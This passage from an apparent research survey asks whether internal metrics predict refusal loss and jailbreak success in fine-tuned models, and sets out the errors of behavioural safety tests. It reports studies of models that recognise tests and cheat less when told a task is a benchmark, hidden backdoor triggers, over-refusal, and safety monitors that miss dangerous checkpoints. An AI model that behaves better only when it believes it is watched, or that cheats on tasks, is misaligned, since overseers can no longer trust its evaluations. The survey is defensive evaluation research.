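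This is the most direct evidence against assuming that a large shift in attention is important, but it comes from ordinary language tasks, and refusal might behave differently. Averaging over a layer could also hide one important head that changed a lot among many that did not. To test this for refusal, a researcher could fine-tune a safe model on harmless data until it refused less, measure how far each head's attention pattern had moved, and then restore the original patterns one head at a time. If restoring the heads that had moved furthest brought back the most refusals, the size of the change would be a useful guide to a head's importance for refusal.

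## Other internal measures tested against what models do

A structural metric can be useful without identifying the cause of refusal if it reliably predicts what a model will do. Researchers have tested how well several internal measures predict behavior, though most of these measures describe the residual stream or the weights rather than attention patterns. The results give a standard for judging head diversity and sink value.

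Many of these studies report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case, such as a successful attack, scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Perfect ranking gives an AUROC of 1, and chance gives 0.5. Below 0.5, negative cases tend to score higher than positive ones.

### A harm score that ranked jailbreaks backwards

Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, tested an attention-based score. They inserted a short learned probe at a fixed place near the start of the prompt and measured how strongly Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's heads attended to it from the end of the prompt. They then trained a classifier on these attention weights to separate harmful prompts from safe ones. On held-out prompts from the same collection, its AUROC was 0.985.

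The researchers then gave the model 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, each both in plain wording and inside a jailbreak. The jailbreaks raised the rate of harmful answers to the harmful requests from 5% to 27%. The AUROC for harmful intent fell from 0.936 to 0.803, which is still fairly good. But among the 100 harmful requests with a jailbreak, the AUROC for whether the attack succeeded was only 0.220, meaning that a successful attack scored higher than a failed one in 22% of pairs.

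A score can detect harmful intent well and still predict attack success badly, because predicting success requires comparing harmful prompts with each other. Suppose four harmless prompts score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and four harmful ones score 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9. The AUROC for harmful intent is 1. Suppose also that the model refuses the two highest-scoring harmful prompts, because they are blatant, and answers the other two. Every successful attack then scores lower than every failed one, so the AUROC for success is 0.

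Something similar may have happened in Llama. Wording that hides the harm in a request could both lower the score and make the model less likely to refuse. Luo and colleagues hypothesize that jailbreaks weaken the features the classifier relies on and separately change the processes that control compliance.

The reversal would matter in practice. A threshold meant to block 5% of harmless prompts blocked 42.5% of the failed attacks but only 14.8% of the successful ones, so 23 of the 27 successful jailbreaks got through. The filter still stopped about 2.6 times as many successful attacks as random blocking would have if it blocked the same share of harmless prompts.

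Four other internal signals, including ordinary attention with nothing inserted, had the same problem as the inserted probe, with AUROCs of 0.145 to 0.248 for attack success on the same prompts. Recomputing the scores for each model gave an AUROC of 0.078 for Qwen, which had only ten successful attacks, and 0.470 for Mistral, which is close to chance. The Llama result is based on 27 successful attacks. A second automated judge counted only 14 of them as successes, but the AUROC was 0.220 with either judge.

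Luo and colleagues also found that a score can seem to detect harmful intent when it is only responding to how the prompts are encoded. The AUROC for harmful intent was 0.85 to 0.89 when they encoded only the harmful prompts, for example by shifting each letter along the alphabet, but it fell to about 0.5, or chance, when they encoded the harmless prompts too.

### Scores trained on outcomes

The attention measurements did contain information about which attacks would work, so the main fault was in what the original classifier had learned to predict. When Luo and colleagues retrained a classifier on the same measurements with attack outcomes as labels, its AUROC was 0.930 on requests it had not seen in training, 0.875 on a type of jailbreak left out of training, and 0.725 on WildJailbreak, a separate collection.

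*The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also trained a measure on outcomes. The researchers kept the attack fixed and changed only the system prompt, which gave the model one of five personalities or none. None of the system prompts mentioned safety. For Llama-2-13B-chat, the attack success rate on 50 harmful requests was 14% without a personality, 6% with an agreeable one and 38% with an open, imaginative one. Without an attack, the model refused the harmful requests under every system prompt.

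The researchers recorded the residual stream at the last token of each prompt. From these 300 examples (six system prompts with 50 requests each), they learned the axis that best separated successful attacks from failed ones. They call the axis refusal-related, but it is not the refusal direction of Arditi and colleagues, which comes from comparing harmful with harmless prompts. In cross-validation, the axis predicted whether individual attacks succeeded with an AUROC of 0.971 to 0.976, depending on the layer. Each system prompt's average position on the axis correlated at 0.94 with its attack success rate.

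That correlation overstates how well the axis predicts success rates. It covers only six points, and the axis was fitted to successes and failures under the same six system prompts, so a prompt with more successes would tend to have a higher average. A fairer test used 15 role prompts that users had shared online, such as "English tutor" and "data analyst". The AUROC for individual attacks was still 0.890, but the correlation with the success rate fell to 0.61, so the axis accounted for about 37% of the variation in success rate between prompts.

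Park and colleagues say their results do not establish a causal role for the axis. A persona might separately change the model's position on the axis and its likelihood of complying. The measure could still help predict attacks, but pushing a model's activations along the axis might not make it safer.

A less specific measure, how far a role prompt moves a model from its default assistant persona, did worse. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.39 to 0.52 between this distance and how often models gave harmful answers across various role prompts. Playing an angel and playing a demon moved a model about equally far, but models gave more harmful answers when playing the demon. Head diversity has a similar weakness, since it can show that heads have changed but not whether the change is for the worse.

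### Monitoring a model during fine-tuning

Comparisons between prompts are only indirectly relevant to fine-tuning, where the question is whether one version of a model is less safe than another. Persona vectors, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues developed at Anthropic in 2025, address this question more directly. Each is a direction in a model's internal states that represents a character trait, such as evil. According to *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), the team found a strong correlation between how far fine-tuning moved a model along a vector and how strongly the model then showed the trait. They also proposed using the vectors to flag suspicious training data before training.

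*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a related feature in GPT-4o, the "toxic persona". Its average activation was enough to tell misaligned fine-tuned models from aligned ones, though only among the models already used in the analysis. Strengthening the feature made the original model misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models, which is causal evidence that the feature contributes to misalignment.

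*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) reports a much stricter test. Emergent misalignment occurs when training on a narrow task, such as giving bad medical advice, makes a model harmful on unrelated topics. This differs from a loss of refusal, and the paper's misalignment rate excludes refusals.

They found directions for seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking, in each of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The harmlessness direction, for example, is the model's average internal state under system prompts that told it to be safe, minus its average under prompts that told it to ignore safety. Every ten training steps, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model and measured how far its average state had moved along each direction.

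They fitted a statistical model to predict the misalignment rate from these seven numbers, using four training datasets. They then tested it on three other datasets, which gave 468 checkpoints from 36 training runs. The researchers counted a checkpoint as dangerous if more than 6% of its answers were misaligned, and 217 of the checkpoints were. The table compares their monitor with others fitted to the same outcomes.

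| What the monitor used | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Shift along seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Shift along an "evil" persona vector | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Size of the whole internal shift | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Size of the weight changes in each layer | 17.1% | 10.8% |
| Total size of the weight changes | 50.2% | 16.7% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

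The persona vector therefore performed fairly well in an independent test, but it flagged a quarter of the safe checkpoints. The two rows on weight changes come closest to measuring how much the attention heads changed, because the training updated only query and value matrices. The total change in these matrices predicted misalignment poorly, but knowing which layers had changed helped considerably.

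The choice of directions also mattered. Seven directions for traits unrelated to safety, such as humour and formality, missed 36.9% of the dangerous checkpoints, and seven random directions missed 43.9%. The kind of statistical model mattered too. A linear model using the same seven safety-related traits missed 16.6% of the dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 21.1% of the safe ones.

In a further experiment, the researchers trained models on dangerous or sensible answers to the same questions about extreme sports. In Llama, the sensible answers caused 72% as much internal shift as the dangerous ones, but training on them produced almost no misalignment in any of the four models (at most 0.46%). *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) reports a possible reason. In 24 versions of Qwen3-8B-Base, each trained towards a different trait, about half the length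 of every internal shift lay along one shared direction. Much of the internal change after fine-tuning may therefore show only that a model was fine-tuned.

Nghiem and colleagues' monitor usually raised the alarm at the same checkpoint where behaviour became dangerous, and was earlier in only 4 of 24 runs. On models in which all the weights had been fine-tuned, it missed about 21.5% of the dangerous checkpoints. On a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model it had not been fitted to, it missed every dangerous checkpoint, and refitting it on that model reduced this to 16.4%. It also failed on models that were already misaligned before training began.

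Measures of how well a model separates harmful from harmless input have given mixed results. In *N-GLARE*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured how distinct a model's internal states are during jailbreaks, ordinary conversations and ideal refusals. Their ranking of more than 40 models by this measure agreed closely with a ranking from over 7,000 attack tests, although the agreement weakened slightly as they added models. They call the measure an early warning signal. When they trained models to be safer, it changed before the refusal rate in 74% of cases, but it changed before the rate of unsafe answers in only 45% of cases and after it in 48%.

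Separation can even improve while behaviour gets worse. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* reports that the separation between harmful and harmless prompts rose slightly, from 0.97 to 1.01, in the guard model whose refusals fell from 35% to 5% after harmless fine-tuning. As in the failure Luo and colleagues found, the model still distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones internally but no longer acted on the difference.

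### Scoring training examples by their effect on the weights

Wang and colleagues used weight changes to predict which training examples would make a model less safe. They first made two reference models, one fine-tuned on harmful answers and one given extra safety training. The weight changes that produced these models define a danger direction and a safety direction. For each harmless-looking training example $z$, they calculated the change $\Delta W_m(z)$ that a single training step would make to weight matrix $m$, and compared it with both directions:

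$$\text{risk}(z) = \sum_m \left\langle \frac{\Delta W_m(z)}{\lVert \Delta W_m(z) \rVert},\; \hat{V}_{\text{danger},m} - \hat{V}_{\text{safety},m} \right\rangle$$

The angle brackets denote a dot product, and the hats mean that each direction has length 1. If an example's change to one matrix has a dot product of 0.30 with the danger direction and 0.05 with the safety direction, that matrix adds 0.25 to the example's risk.

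To test the scores, they ranked the examples in a dataset, took five groups of 1,000, ranging from the riskiest to the safest, and trained a separate model on each group. The table gives the percentage of plain harmful requests that each model answered harmfully when the training examples came from Dolly, a collection of ordinary instructions.

| Model | Riskiest | Second | Third | Fourth | Safest |
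|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 71.3% | 29.5% | 10.2% | 7.3% | 2.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.8% | 57.3% | 37.5% | 5.3% | 4.7% |
| Llama-2-7B | 45.3% | 14.7% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 0.4% |

This is among the strongest results for any internal measure, because the researchers calculated the scores before observing the behaviour of newly trained models. They repeated the test with a second dataset and a second danger direction, and harm fell at every step in 10 of the 12 settings. Five groups would fall in this exact order by chance once in 120 tries, but the settings are not independent because they share models and data.

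The scores also transferred between models. When the researchers used scores from Qwen3-8B to choose training data for Llama-3.1-8B, the rate of harmful answers was 79.6% after training on the riskiest group and 28.0% after training on the safest. Scores from Qwen3-8B also worked on a Qwen model four times as large, where the rates were 28.9% and 2.0%.

Wang and colleagues also ranked the examples with a simpler method, using a separate model that rates the safety of text. This method was nearly as good as the weight-based scores at separating the riskiest group from the safest, with an average gap of 43.8 points compared with 49.9. The main advantage of the weight-based scores was in ordering the groups in between, since the simpler method got the full order right in only one of six settings.

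Without the division by $\lVert \Delta W_m(z) \rVert$, examples with short answers tended to get high scores, and the gap for Qwen on Dolly shrank from 68.7 points to 12.5. The researchers calculated the scores from a version of the model in which small weight changes had a large effect on measured safety, so the method relied on behavioural measurements before it made any predictions. With a less sensitive version, the gap was 37.3 points.

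Related methods do less well when the harm is further from the training data. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) reports an attempt to link insecure code examples to the harmful answers a model gave on other topics after training on that code. The AUROC was only 0.604, compared with 0.552 for the model before that training.

### A structural shift that came with over-refusal

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions*, studied an internal shift that accompanied too many refusals, whereas the concern so far has been too few. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on sets of 100,000 examples, varying the share of safety data, in which the answers to harmful requests are mostly stock refusals. They recorded the residual stream across all layers, found its main directions of variation, and measured how closely the third matched the corresponding direction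 in a model trained without safety data, with a score of 1 meaning a perfect match.

| Share of safety data | Match with the original direction | False refusals |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 63% |
| 20% | 0.91 | 79% |
| 40% | 0.85 | 84% |
| 60% | 0.84 | 82% |
| 80% | 0.77 | 85% |
| 100% | 0.75 | 97% |

Across all 11 shares tested, the correlation between the match and false refusals is −0.94. The models with the largest internal shifts wrongly refused the most, so a developer who took the shift as a sign of lost refusals would have been wrong about the direction.

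The false-refusal figures are somewhat doubtful. A rate of 63% is very high for a model trained without safety data, and the paper defines the figure as "the precision of rejecting benign prompts", which is not what refusal rate usually means. The correlation has an obvious common cause, the share of safety data. The researchers did not test whether the match predicted false refusals in models trained some other way.

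They did try to change the structure directly, by adding a term to the training loss. If $q_i$ is the share of the variation in the chosen layers' residual stream that lies along the $i$-th strongest direction, this term is

$$\mathcal{L} = -(q_1 + q_2 + \dots + q_k)$$

The sum in brackets is the combined share of the $k$ strongest directions. Because of the minus sign, the loss falls as this share rises, so training favours concentration. For example, if the share rises from 0.6 to 0.8, the loss falls from −0.6 to −0.8. The explanation next to the formula also describes this effect, but the abstract describes the opposite, a penalty on too much concentration.

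Training with this term raised the model's score on XSTest, the main benchmark for false refusals, from 0.51 to 0.86, and improved its results on all four safety benchmarks reported. This fits the paper's claim that concentration causes false refusals if the abstract is right, but conflicts with it if the formula is right, because more concentration then went with fewer false refusals. Until someone resolves this discrepancy, Liu, Zhou and colleagues have shown that internal structure and over-refusal can change together, but not which kind of structure is better.

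### How head diversity compares

The measures that best predicted behaviour each targeted a specific kind of behaviour, such as complying with a jailbreak or giving harmful advice, and researchers had calibrated them on models' outputs. Both the specific target and the calibration seem to be necessary. Luo and colleagues' first classifier had learned to recognize harmful prompts but not to predict answers, and it ranked attacks backwards until they trained it on outcomes. The monitors that Nghiem and colleagues compared were all calibrated on outputs, but those based on random directions or the total size of the weight changes still missed many dangerous checkpoints.

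Head diversity, as the Specialization Index survey uses it, has no built-in connection to refusal, and the survey did not calibrate it on refusals.

Head diversity might still be useful if it is calibrated. The size of the whole internal shift is just as general a measure, and Nghiem and colleagues found 76% of the dangerous checkpoints with it after fitting it to each model's behaviour. A developer who fine-tunes the same model many times with the same method could test whether head diversity falls when that model loses refusals. The result might not carry over to another model, since even the seven-trait monitor had to be refitted for a larger Qwen. The relationship could also reverse, as it did for the survey author's embedding metric when one category of statements was left out.

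## Behavioural tests, their errors, and how to pair them with structural metrics

Calibrating a structural metric means comparing it with models' answers, so errors in the test of those answers carry over into the metric. If head diversity falls while the harmful score rises by five points, the comparison is informative only if the rise reflects a change in the model's behaviour rather than an error in the test.

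### How testers measure refusal after fine-tuning

A tester sends the same harmful requests to the original model and the fine-tuned one, under the same settings, and a judge marks each answer as harmful or not. The judge may be a simple program, another language model or a person. Plain requests, attack prompts and further fine-tuning each test a different kind of robustness. The tester also needs harmless requests that look harmful, because a model that refused everything would score perfectly on the other tests.

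A good result on one of these tests is weak evidence of a good result on the others. Park and colleagues, who varied only the system prompt, got no harmful answers to plain requests from any of seven open chat models under any of six system prompts, so a tester who used only plain requests would have called all seven models safe. But one attack succeeded on Llama-2-7B 2% of the time under the default prompt and 58% of the time under a prompt describing a conscientious personality. Another attack's success rate on Llama-3.1-8B fell from 54% under the default prompt to as low as 2% under one of the personalities. In 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one personality made the attack more successful than the default did.

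Four public benchmarks supply most of the prompts in this field. HarmBench (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) has 400 harmful text requests and a common procedure for running automated attacks with them. The procedure fixes details such as answer length so that success rates from different attacks are comparable. SORRY-Bench has 440 plain requests, ten in each of 44 categories, from death threats to unqualified medical advice. Its judge decides whether each answer gives substantial help.

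StrongREJECT, by Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), grades how useful a harmful answer would be. Its judge decides whether the model refused and rates the answer from 1 to 5 for how specific and how convincing it is:

$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing} - 2}{8}$$

A vague answer with two ratings of 2 scores 0.25, but a yes-or-no judge might count it as a full success for the attacker. The difference matters after fine-tuning because fine-tuning can damage a model's general ability along with its refusals.

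OR-Bench tests over-refusal with about 80,000 harmless requests that a language model produced by rewriting harmful ones. A subset of about 1,000 contains requests that many models refuse. The benchmark also includes 600 toxic prompts to identify models that avoid over-refusal by accepting everything.

*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) reports that conclusions about how fine-tuning affects safety can change with the benchmark and the judge.

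### Keyword judges and model judges

The simplest judge is a program that looks for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot" and counts every answer without one as harmful. It misses answers in which the model apologizes and then complies, and it counts nonsense as compliance. It is especially unsuitable for studying fine-tuning because fine-tuning changes a model's phrasing.

For example, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, asked a fine-tuned Llama model for abuse aimed at Asian students and sampled more than one answer. The model called the user xenophobic and said they should be ashamed in one answer, and wrote the abuse in another. The first answer is a refusal, but it contains no stock refusal phrase, so a keyword judge would probably have counted both as harmful.

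Model judges read the whole answer and handle this case correctly, but they make other mistakes. The creators of SORRY-Bench made their judge by fine-tuning a Mistral model on 2,640 answers that people had labelled. Its agreement with human labels, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.81. Kappa corrects the raw agreement $a$ for the agreement $c$ that one would expect by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{a - c}{1 - c}$$

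A kappa of 0.81 means the judge and the human agree on 90.5% of answers, if chance alone would produce agreement half the time. That is good for a judge, but the remaining 9.5% is as large as many of the effects researchers want to measure.

The size of the distortion is easy to calculate. Let $p$ be the true share of harmful answers, $t$ the share of harmful answers that the judge recognizes, and $f$ the share of acceptable answers that it wrongly marks as harmful. The tester will see

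$$p_{\text{observed}} = t\,p + f\,(1-p)$$

With $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.1$, a true harm rate of 10% is measured as 18%, and a true rate of 20% is measured as 26%. The measured rate therefore rises by only about 44% when the true rate doubles.

This would be tolerable if the judge made the same errors on every model, because the models' ranking would not change. But fine-tuning can change the error rates. For example, if a model's true rate stays at 10% while its answers become terser and odder, so that $f$ rises from 0.05 to 0.15, the observed rate rises from 13.5% to 22.5%. The model then looks less safe even though its true rate has not changed. A tester can catch this by hand-labelling a sample of answers from each model, estimating $t$ and $f$ separately for each, and solving the equation for $p$.

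A yes-or-no label also hides how bad an answer is. Fraser and colleagues report two models' answers to a request for insults to use on a relative. A fine-tuned Llama produced a harmless remark about the economy, and a fine-tuned Mistral produced a list of crude insults. The SORRY-Bench judge marked both as fulfilling the request, although a separate tool scored their toxicity at 0.040 and 0.899 on a scale from 0 to 1. A structural metric that tracked severity well could therefore appear to fail when compared with yes-or-no labels.

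### What 60 prompts can tell you

Even a perfect judge sees only the prompts in the test. Tests with about 60 prompts per condition are common, and Nguyen and colleagues used that number for each type of attack in their comparison of training methods. If $\hat p$ is the observed share of harmful answers among $n$, the Wilson interval, a standard 95% confidence interval for a proportion, runs between the two values of

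$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

The interval runs from 4.7% to 20.1% for 6 harmful answers out of 60, and from 11.8% to 31.8% for 12 out of 60. The second rate is twice the first, yet a true rate of 15% would fit both results. Even 0 harmful answers out of 60 would fit a true rate of up to 6.0%.

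Even when the intervals overlap, a prompt-by-prompt comparison can show a difference, because both models answered the same 60 prompts. If the fine-tuned model failed on the original six prompts and on six new ones, all six changes went the same way, which would happen by chance only about 3% of the time. If it instead failed on ten new prompts and recovered on four of the original six, the totals would still be 6 and 12, but a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 18% of the time. Readers can't distinguish these cases when a paper reports only the totals.

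Adding prompts reduces sampling error slowly. Distinguishing a rate of 10% from one of 20% with 80% reliability takes about 200 prompts per model if the two sets of answers are independent. With the 440 prompts of SORRY-Bench, an observed rate of 10% has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points either way. These figures also treat the prompts as a random sample of the harmful requests people make, which no benchmark really is.

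### Repeated runs and random seeds

Sampling error concerns the prompts, but Fraser and colleagues asked how much the result changes when the prompts stay the same and something trivial is varied. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 on the Dolly and Alpaca instruction collections, after removing safety-related questions and cutting each collection to 14,624 examples. They trained with LoRA for five passes over the data, saved the model after each pass, and repeated every run with five random seeds, which affect details such as the order of the examples. With a further experiment on Llama, this gave 150 checkpoints, which they tested on SORRY-Bench.

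Fine-tuning raised the harmful score in every setting, but the size of the increase was much less consistent. In the most extreme case, Llama after four passes over Dolly, the score was 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. On 440 prompts, that is a difference of about 40 harmful answers between two models that a paper would describe identically. Results also varied when the researchers tested the same model five times with random sampling, generally more for fine-tuned models than for the originals.

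A range of 9 points over five runs suggests a standard deviation of about 4 points. If that were typical, two training methods tested with one run each could easily differ by 10 points by chance. With five runs each, their averages could differ by about 5 points by chance. Most settings in the study varied less than this worst case, but many published comparisons of defences use single runs and report differences of this size.

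Variation between seeds is a nuisance, but it can also be used to test a structural metric. Models from two seeds are different models, and if one really answers 40 more harmful requests than the other, something inside them must differ. A metric that could identify the more harmful one would have passed a hard test, because the data, method and amount of training are all the same. Variation between repeated tests of one model, by contrast, is only measurement error, and it limits how well even a perfect metric could correlate with the measured rates. If the true rates of a set of checkpoints had a standard deviation of 5 points and the measurement error had one of 4, that correlation would be only 0.78.

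Raising the temperature, which makes the choice of each token more random, increased the Llama models' average harmful scores but had no clear effect on the Mistral models. In the further experiment, the researchers replaced the answers in the training data with answers that Llama itself had written. Training on these did far less damage, so most of the harm seems to come from the new content, and much less from updating the weights.

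Fraser and colleagues describe both starting models as instruction-tuned, but the names and links they give belong to the versions without instruction tuning. If they used those versions, part of the rise in harmful answers may come from the models learning to follow instructions rather than from losing trained refusals. The findings about seeds and repeated tests would still hold.

In a smaller test on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuning lowered the harmful score. The researchers suspect that OpenAI adds safety measures during fine-tuning or when the model answers. Outsiders cannot tell whether the model itself became safer.

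### Fine-tuned models that people share

Laboratory fine-tunes may not resemble those people download. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) audited public checkpoints on 15 benchmarks with 12,538 prompts, using the majority vote of three judges. It compared each checkpoint with the official instruction-tuned version of the same model. The table gives the loss in points for the Llama-3.2-1B family, and a positive number means the checkpoint did worse.

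| Checkpoint | Harmful requests | Cyber misuse | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B (no instruction tuning) | +17.5 | +34.5 | −3.5 |
| Aegis-SFT-DPO | +14.2 | +29.9 | +0.8 |
| Instruct-v2-FC | +5.7 | −4.3 | +1.7 |
| code-instruct | +3.1 | +2.1 | −12.6 |
| CyberXP_Agent | +2.0 | −16.2 | −10.3 |
| Abliterated | +1.9 | −0.7 | +2.0 |
| APIGen-FC-v0.1 | +1.1 | +4.9 | +0.9 |
| Vikhr-Instruct | −6.2 | −11.6 | +0.5 |

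The average loss on harmful requests was 4.9 points. It falls to 3.1 without the first row, which is not a fine-tune of the instruction-tuned model, and to 1.3 without Aegis-SFT-DPO as well. The average does not estimate the loss to expect from a randomly chosen download, because Han and Takahashi chose well-documented checkpoints and the sample includes deliberately unsafe models. In the Qwen3-1.7B family, they found no average loss on harmful requests, and the checkpoints got worse mainly by refusing too many harmless requests.

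The "abliterated" model lost only 1.9 points, even though that name usually means someone has edited a model to remove refusal. Either the edit worked badly, or the official model refused too little for removing refusals to matter much, or an average over five quite different benchmarks is not very sensitive to refusal. In each case, a structural metric that flagged this checkpoint would be counted as wrong if the audit's results were used as labels.

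Han and Takahashi also built a patch from a safety direction in the official model and added it to the weights of each checkpoint. On the Llama models, the patch raised the score for harmful requests by about 8.5 points, more than fine-tuning had lowered it. The patch did not undo the fine-tuning, so the checkpoints still differed internally from the official model. Judged by their distance from that model, they would still have appeared damaged, even though they scored better than it did.

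### What behavioural tests miss

Behavioural tests cover only the prompts that somebody thought to try. A model might comply with harmful requests only when a particular phrase appears, and no benchmark would contain that phrase. Comparing the model's internals with those of the original can help. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared individual MLP neurons in fine-tuned models with the same neurons in the original versions. Some of the models had deliberately planted triggers, and the comparison helped an auditor find the hidden behaviour. This is quite close to reading damage from structural change, but it was useful because it showed which neurons had changed and what they responded to. A single average over the network would not have shown either.

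Another weakness is that models can recognize tests and might behave better during them. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which discusses OpenAI's system card (the safety document that accompanies a release), lists more signs of this awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. Researchers looked for this awareness inside Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that the internal readings linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. According to cheema, Anthropic says little about how, or how much, the awareness changed those choices.

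One informal experiment, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), did find a large effect. On a task that tempts models to cheat, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same sentence reduced the rate only from 57% to 53%. The experiment, which peralice calls very tentative, measured cheating on tasks, not refusals. Still, if the harmful requests in a benchmark similarly reveal that the model is being tested, and it refuses more often as a result, the harmful score will be too low.

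Anthropic's tools can reveal such awareness when a model doesn't mention it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one model to describe an internal state in words and another to rebuild the state from the description. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions showed that the model sometimes believed it was being tested but did not say so. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, considers such work urgent because reading outputs and written reasoning may catch fewer problems as models do more of their thinking without writing it down.

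But Lindsey also writes that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, even though Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on them. The team behind this assessment has full access to its own models and good reason to favour the methods. The tools it assessed read the content of internal states and are far more informative than an average over attention patterns.

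Test recognition also affects attention metrics, because computing them requires running prompts through the model, and a model that recognizes a prompt as a test will process it as one. Metrics that depend only on the weights avoid this problem, but they contain no information about how the model handles any particular request.

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, argues in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* that testing outputs alone has deep flaws, but that interpretability has equally fundamental ones. He considers it a mistake to demand rigour only of output testing. That seems right, and for ordinary loss of refusal the case for behavioural tests is even stronger, because the harm is an answer that a tester can read.

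Simple tests still find serious faults in the newest models. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) says that an early version of the model rarely refused requests for help with evading biological screening when OpenAI had switched off the separate filters that normally surround it. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. Versions with all the production safeguards had refused throughout, so a test of the finished product alone would have missed the fault. Tests of a fine-tuned model that runs behind a filter could easily miss a fault in the same way.

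### A structural alarm on 100 checkpoints

An invented example illustrates how useful a structural metric with known error rates would be. A company has 100 fine-tuned checkpoints, and fine-tuning has weakened refusal in 20 of them. The metric correctly flags 80% of those 20 and wrongly flags 20% of the other 80.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakened | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Sound | 16 | 64 | 80 |
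| Total | 32 | 68 | 100 |

Half of the 32 flags are wrong, so a flag alone doesn't justify rejecting a checkpoint. Flags are still informative, because a flagged checkpoint has a 50% chance of being weakened, compared with 20% for a checkpoint picked at random. If the company ran its expensive tests only on flagged checkpoints, it would save about two thirds of the cost but unknowingly release four weakened models.

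A flag is less likely to be right when fewer checkpoints are weakened. If only 5 of the 100 checkpoints were weakened, the same alarm would catch 4 of them and wrongly flag 19 sound ones, so about one flag in six would be right. If a developer improves the training process so that fewer checkpoints are weakened, a larger share of the flags will therefore be wrong, even though the metric hasn't changed.

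A very easy alternative to the alarm is to send each checkpoint 50 harmful requests and count the harmful answers. Suppose sound models answer 5% of such requests harmfully, weakened models answer 20% harmfully, and the company flags any checkpoint that gives five or more harmful answers. With an accurate judge, this test would catch 98% of the weakened checkpoints and wrongly flag 10% of the sound ones. Both rates are better than the alarm's.

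If the weakened models answered only 10% of the requests harmfully, the quick test would catch just 57% of them, fewer than the alarm's 80%. If the two methods' errors were independent, a company that followed up every checkpoint flagged by either one would catch about 18 of the 20, but it would also follow up about 23 false flags. So a structural metric is most useful for damage that is too slight for a short test to detect, or that plain requests don't reveal. Nobody has yet measured error rates like these for head diversity or sink value.

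### How to validate a structural metric

A convincing study would need many checkpoints from each model family. If the alarm caught 80% of 20 weakened checkpoints, the confidence interval for its catch rate would run from 58% to 92%. With 100 weakened checkpoints, it would still run from 71% to 87%. The checkpoints should vary in training data, method and length, with several seeds for each combination. Some should be controls in which the weights change but refusal probably doesn't, such as models trained on their own answers. If the metric also flags these controls, it is responding to fine-tuning in general rather than to weakened refusal.

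The researchers would have to fix their predictions before seeing any answers, by publishing the metric's formula, the prompts they compute it on, the threshold and, above all, the predicted direction. Several internal measures have pointed in opposite directions on different datasets, and a researcher who can choose the direction afterwards will nearly always find a relationship. The researchers should also define "weakened" in advance, for example as a rise of at least 10 points in the harmful score on several hundred prompts. A different team that doesn't know the metric's values should then do the testing.

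Researchers should leave whole model families out of the calibration to test whether the threshold carries over to a model from another company. They should report results separately for each family, because a pooled correlation can have the opposite sign from the correlation within every family. It would also be useful to know whether the metric can rank checkpoints that differ only in random seed.

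Behavioural tests need as much care as the structural metric. Attacks should be adaptive, meaning rebuilt for each checkpoint. In Lan and colleagues' experiment, a rebuilt attack worked much better than an old one, so a study that reused old attacks could mistake a weak model for a robust one. Several system prompts, repeated sampling, two unrelated judges and a sample of human labels would address the other errors. The study should also measure over-refusal and general ability.

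Finally, the metric has to outperform predictors that are easier to obtain, including the total distance the weights have moved, the training loss and a 50-prompt refusal test. Most importantly, the metric and the 50-prompt test together should predict the full results better than the 50-prompt test alone. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, argues for judging interpretability methods on objective tasks of this kind, and cites Anthropic's work on test awareness, in which simple steering of a model's activations did better than complex methods. A study like this would cost far less than training a single large model, and many open checkpoints already exist.

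### A working rule

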